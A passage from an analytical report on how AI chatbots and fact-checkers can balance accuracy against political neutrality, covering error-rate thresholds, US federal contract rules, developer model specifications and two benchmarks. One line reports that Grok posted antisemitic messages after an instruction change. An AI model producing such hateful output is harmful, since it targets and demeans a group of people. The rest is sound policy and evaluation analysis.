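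Politically mixed raters often fail to agree. On Community Notes, they reached no decision on 85% of the notes that called a post misleading. A chatbot can't wait for a panel of raters before each reply, but its developer could use one to label test claims or to judge claims that thousands of users ask about.

Spending on accuracy is the only option here that can reduce mistakes about both sides at once. In the earlier example, it also shrank the gap between the two sides' true claims from 12.5 points to less than half a point. But research cannot settle a claim about an unrecorded private meeting, so the developer still needs a rule for claims that remain in doubt.

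### Setting a different threshold for each side

Suppose the moderately skilled checker gets better evidence. It used to give 60% to 200 of Side A's claims and 600 of Side B's. Now it can split each group in half and give one half 40% and the other 80%. Its scores are still calibrated on both sides.

| Score | Side A: claims | Side A: false | Side B: claims | Side B: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
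| 10% | 800 | 80 | 400 | 40 |
| 40% | 100 | 40 | 300 | 120 |
| 80% | 100 | 80 | 300 | 240 |

With a 50% threshold for everyone, the checker flags only the claims it scores at 80%. Its error rates are unequal, but the developer can equalise them by lowering Side A's threshold to 30%.

| | Side A, threshold 50% | Side A, threshold 30% | Side B, threshold 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm rate | 2.5% | 10% | 10% |
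| Miss rate | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| Precision | 80% | 60% | 80% |
| Wrong verdicts | 140 | 160 | 220 |

Lowering the threshold for Side A means that a claim with a 40% chance of being false gets a flag if it comes from Side A but passes if it comes from Side B. The checker flags 100 such claims from Side A, catching 40 false ones and wrongly flagging 60 true ones. It passes 300 such claims from Side B, of which 120 are false. Side B's verdicts don't change, so its speakers and readers gain only the knowledge that Side A's error rates now match Side B's.

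The developer would also struggle to explain the two thresholds. By the formula given earlier, a threshold of 50% implies that a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, while a threshold of 30% implies that a miss is 2.3 times as harmful. By using 30% for Side A, the developer would be claiming that an uncorrected falsehood matters more when it comes from that side. A truthful Side A speaker whose claim scored 40% would have good reason to wish to be on Side B, and Long considers that complaint a sign of unfairness.

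### What US government contracts require

In Executive Order 14319, the White House required the language models that federal agencies buy to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. In memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Vought (2025) told agencies how to put these requirements into contracts. Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies' spending.

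Truth-seeking requires a model to answer truthfully and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is "incomplete or contradictory". The second requirement is close to calibration, although it involves no numbers. Ideological neutrality forbids manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas", and it bars developers from intentionally building in hidden partisan judgements.

Neither principle requires equal flag rates or equal error rates. The rule for developers is about intent, so it comes closest to requiring the same standard of evidence for each party. A developer who deliberately set a lower threshold for one party's claims would probably break that rule, unless publishing the thresholds made the judgement visible enough to users.

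Trump's executive order on "woke" AI appears to put accuracy first if it conflicts with balance. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes the order's statement that the government must not buy models that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas". Flagging true claims to even out the totals would be much like making that sacrifice.

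No benchmark can measure a developer's intentions, so Vought relies mostly on paperwork. Every vendor must supply an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training and test results, guidance for users and a way to report biased answers. For riskier uses, an agency can also ask for paired-prompt test results, the model's accuracy on ambiguous and straightforward questions, and the model's instructions for responding when reliable sources conflict. Vought sets no passing score for any of these. A vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose its contract. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

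The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting officers, applies the memorandum but defines neutrality differently. Under its standard contract clause, a model must not by default "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint." The clause also forbids default answers that promote or disadvantage a party or viewpoint, unless the user asks for a particular perspective.

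This wording covers a model's effects as well as its developer's intentions, which could cause trouble when one side makes more false claims. Suppose a perfect fact-checker flags 200 of Side A's claims and 400 of Side B's. Side B could argue that the model systematically disadvantages it. The contractor could answer that the model favours neither side, because it applies the same test to every claim. The clause lists truth-seeking as an equal obligation and doesn't settle which reading is right. The contractor's reading makes more sense, since otherwise no model could satisfy both obligations.

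Contractors must test for bias, using paired prompts "where feasible", and check every year that the model still complies. If they fail to fix a problem, the department can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system or end the contract. The letter requires officials to set minimum accuracy levels when they invite bids, but for bias it requires only testing and a plan to reduce it. Officials will therefore have to decide how uneven a model's answers may be. A cautious contractor might aim for matching answers to every pair of prompts, including pairs where the evidence favours one side.

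The letter leaves out national security systems and the contracts under which companies manage and operate the department's sites.

### What developers ask of their own models

OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises the guidance around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. That value includes being truthful about what the model knows and is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

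Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that a model may take a side when asked but otherwise approaches questions objectively. 林 (2026), in *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理*, adds that a model shouldn't adopt a viewpoint just because it guesses that the user holds it. Under these rules, a model should apply the same standard of evidence to both sides and help both equally. It should also disregard the user's politics when stating facts, so that a liberal and a conservative who ask the same factual question get the same facts.

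Evaluators can test that last requirement by posing as users with different politics and asking identical questions, as Timoneda did. Testing how a model handles lopsided evidence is harder, because OpenAI's published definition of one-sided coverage gives no cut-off. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar to the old one overall and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model what to do in hard cases. For political claims, the hard cases are claims that are probably but not certainly false. OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec.

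Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude, which puts more weight on character. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated, to give balanced information on contested questions and, by default, to keep its opinions on divisive issues to itself. This reticence is meant to apply mainly where informed people disagree about values or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should generally say so, even if some people dislike the answer. But the constitution doesn't define "clear", and Anthropic's paired-prompt test doesn't score accuracy, so it can't show whether Claude follows this part.

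xAI publishes the standing instructions it gives Grok. In July 2025, they told Grok to look for sources representing all parties when a question involved current events or statistics, and to assume that subjective views in the media were biased. They also told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were "well substantiated". xAI deleted that last line from the instructions for the bot on X within days, after Grok had posted antisemitic messages there.

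Requiring claims to be well substantiated sets a single standard of evidence, at least as written. The instruction about sources is also a form of equal treatment, but it covers only the search. It doesn't give Grok the rule it needs for weighing sources if one party's turn out to be much weaker. An outsider could check whether Grok cites sources from each side, but would have to record which instructions were in force, because xAI can change them quickly.

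### Rules in other countries

Peters and colleagues cite two European Union laws that require companies to assess AI's effects on elections. Article 34 of the Digital Services Act makes very large platforms and search engines assess risks to civic debate and elections. Annex III of the AI Act classes systems intended to influence voting as high-risk, which probably leaves out most general-purpose chatbots. Neither law specifies which of the five meanings of balance applies, and Peters and colleagues note that no standard audit exists for checking compliance.

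China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values" and improve the accuracy of their output, not to balance political camps. A developer that sells in several countries may therefore need its models to behave differently in each. In the United States, Vought lets agencies ask vendors about any changes they made to a model to satisfy a foreign government.

British broadcasting rules don't apply to chatbots, but they are a useful model. Television and radio news must show "due impartiality", and the regulator, Ofcom, defines "due" as appropriate to the subject, so broadcasters don't have to give every view equal time. Reports can therefore say that one side's figures are wrong, but the system relies on a regulator that can hear complaints and judge each programme.

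### Whether one standard is neutral enough

Fisher and colleagues would say none of these rules can produce a neutral model. They argue that people judge neutrality from their own political positions, and that training data, algorithms and conversations with users all introduce bias. But they adopt the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree, so developers can still get closer to it.

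Proposed ways to approximate political neutrality work at three levels. In a single answer, a model can refuse, avoid taking a position, present a range of reasonable views or disclose its slant. A whole system can respond uniformly, or its makers can explain how they built it. A society can have many models with different leanings, so that none dominates. Each approach has drawbacks. A variety of slanted models, for example, might suit people who compare several, but others might use only the one that agrees with them.

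The opposing view is that a fact-checker is neutral enough if it applies one standard of evidence to every claim. Whether a city raised its bus fares doesn't depend on anybody's politics. Under a single standard, unequal results come from the claims and the available evidence, and supporters of a side that gets more flags can reduce them by making fewer false claims. Long's and Hedden's arguments about error rates support this view, and so does Ofcom's idea of due impartiality.

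Fisher and colleagues reply, reasonably, that somebody has to choose the standard. Suppose a checker trusts health agencies over independent doctors and applies that rule to everybody. If Side B distrusts the agencies, the rule will count against Side B more often, even though the checker never looks at a speaker's party. Andreou and Sirivianos found that trust in institutions divides raters on Community Notes in much the same way.

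A defender of the single standard can answer that distrust doesn't make an agency wrong. The developer can check 500 of the agency's past statements that later records confirmed or refuted, do the same for the independent doctors, and trust each source according to how often it was right. This makes the choice of sources a factual question, but only where such records exist. For something like a forecast about a new tax, the developer has to use judgement, and people on the two sides may reasonably want different sources.

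The two positions are therefore closer than they look. Fisher and colleagues show that a developer has to disclose and defend the standard. Their argument doesn't show that the developer should adjust verdicts until both sides fare equally well, because that would also build in one contestable idea of balance, and it would add errors.

### Tests that score accuracy and neutrality separately

If a test combines accuracy and balance into one grade, a developer can raise that grade by sacrificing one for the other. Two evaluations from 2026 grade the two separately.

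Forum AI's test of news answers, mentioned earlier, is called *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). Of its 3,135 prompts, 1,500 come from online discussions, 750 were written by experts and 885 are synthetic. Senior journalists, policy experts and intelligence professionals set the standards, and other specialists applied them to sample answers. The researchers then adjusted AI judges to match the specialists. The judges score each answer for neutrality, factual accuracy and the quality of its sources.

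The neutrality test first sorts prompts into types such as factual, loaded and value-based questions, because a neutral answer to one type may be a biased answer to another. A model should balance its answers to questions about values but correct false premises in loaded questions "without overcorrection", so it doesn't fail the test just for correcting one side more often. The test assesses only whether an answer is approximately neutral, and Wilde and colleagues accept that reasonable people could draw the line elsewhere. The full rules are proprietary, so outsiders can't check where a correction becomes an overcorrection.

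The table shows results for models available in May 2026, all with web search.

| | Answers judged neutral | Answers with no false claim | Average share of claims that were false | Claims per answer | Lean of biased answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 74.8% | 91.1% | 0.85% | 13.9 | 15.5 to 1, left |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 75.4% | 3.07% | 11.5 | 4.9 to 1, left |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.2% | 58.9% | 4.30% | 17.0 | 12.7 to 1, left |
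| Grok 4.3 | 70.1% | 57.1% | 3.62% | 19.0 | 4.2 to 1, right |

ChatGPT made by far the fewest factual errors but ranked third for neutrality. Claude was almost level with Gemini on neutrality, yet 41% of its answers contained a false claim. A buyer who saw only one of these scores would choose a different model depending on which it was. The accuracy ranking also depends on whether errors are counted per claim or per answer. Grok's claims were false less often than Claude's, but more of Grok's answers contained an error, perhaps because they contained more claims.

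The specialists agreed more about whether an answer was neutral (0.72) than about whether a claim was true (0.39), on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They disagreed mostly about how strictly to read a claim, such as the claim that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy problem. With clear instructions, experts can apparently recognise a slanted answer more consistently than they can judge whether a loosely worded claim is true.

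The AI fact-checker also tends to reject too many claims. In Wilde and colleagues' test, its reported averages imply that it rejected about a quarter of the claims the experts accepted. The test claims must have been unusually hard, because it called fewer than 5% of the claims in the models' ordinary answers false. Senior fact-checkers reviewed more than 200 of its disagreements with the experts and found that it was right or had raised a reasonable doubt in 60% of them. The fact-checker therefore raises some false alarms, and NewsBench doesn't show whether it does so equally often for claims that help the left and claims that help the right.

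Polistemics, the test of how models explain parties' positions, separately scores faithfulness to the evidence, impartiality and "epistemic calibration", which means sounding as sure as the evidence allows. In the German part, the three models averaged 98% for impartiality but only 85% for calibration. They seldom praised or attacked a party. More often, they sounded confident about a party's position when the passage they had was vague or contradicted another passage.

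Peters and colleagues also removed the relevant passage. GPT-5.4 always declined to give a position without it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash usually noted that the evidence was missing but often answered from memory anyway. Those answers matched the party's real position 93% of the time for Claude and 79% for Qwen. They count as failures in the test because a model's memory goes out of date when a party changes its policy, although many users would have preferred Claude's answer to none.

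Scores were high on average but differed between parties. With clear evidence, scores for the German parties ranged from 94% to 99%. Across all conditions, the gap between the best- and worst-scoring parties averaged 4.7 points for GPT-5.4, 8.3 for Claude and 11.9 for Qwen. When the evidence was missing, Qwen scored 28 points lower on Die Linke, a left-wing party, than on the others. The models also toned down parties' language, and they conveyed the AfD's more accurately when the researchers hid its name. A uniformly mild tone misrepresents a party with harsh rhetoric more than one that already speaks mildly, even though it may sound neutral.

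No humans checked the AI judges in Polistemics, and some patterns in the German results didn't appear in the Dutch ones. Neither test measures a model's false alarm and miss rates for each side's claims. But NewsBench shows why developers should report accuracy, neutrality and agreement among labellers separately, and Polistemics shows why they should break results down by party and by the quality of the evidence.

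### What to report for each side

A useful report would give a chatbot's results for each side, with enough detail for others to dispute them. The table is an example of such a report for the improved checker with a single threshold of 50%, based on a random sample of 1,000 claims from each side. The margins are 95% confidence intervals, in percentage points.

| | Side A | Side B | State alongside it |
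|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 20% ± 2.5 | 40% ± 3.0 | How the developer chose the claims and assigned them to sides |
| Flag rate | 10% ± 1.9 | 30% ± 2.8 | The threshold, the model version and its instructions |
| False alarm rate | 2.5% ± 1.1 | 10% ± 2.4 | The number of true claims (800 and 600) |
| Miss rate | 60% ± 6.8 | 40% ± 4.8 | The number of false claims (200 and 400) |
| Share false among claims scored 10% | 10% ± 2.1 | 10% ± 2.9 | How the developer obtained the scores |
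| Share false among claims scored 40% | 40% ± 9.6 | 40% ± 5.5 | Whether the model knew the speaker's party |
| Share false among claims scored 80% | 80% ± 7.8 | 80% ± 4.5 | Results with the party hidden or swapped |
| Refusals | None | None | The reason for each refusal, the topic and a separate count of hedged answers |

This report shows Side B's supporters that the checker is four times as likely to flag their true claims as the other side's. It also shows that claims with the same score are false equally often on both sides, so the checker isn't exaggerating the chance that Side B's claims are false. A report with only one of these facts would mislead them.

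The margins allow for luck in drawing the sample but not for disputed labels, which can matter more. Suppose Side B's labellers decide that 40 of the 240 claims the checker correctly flagged on their side are true. By their labels, the checker has wrongly flagged 100 of 640 true claims, and its false alarm rate rises from 10% to about 16%. That change is more than twice the margin in the table. The developer should also report every figure under each camp's labels and publish the disputed claims.

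US agencies may not need a new rule to ask for such a report. The Department of Energy's clause already gives the government a say in which tests contractors run and lets it request their results on bias and accuracy.
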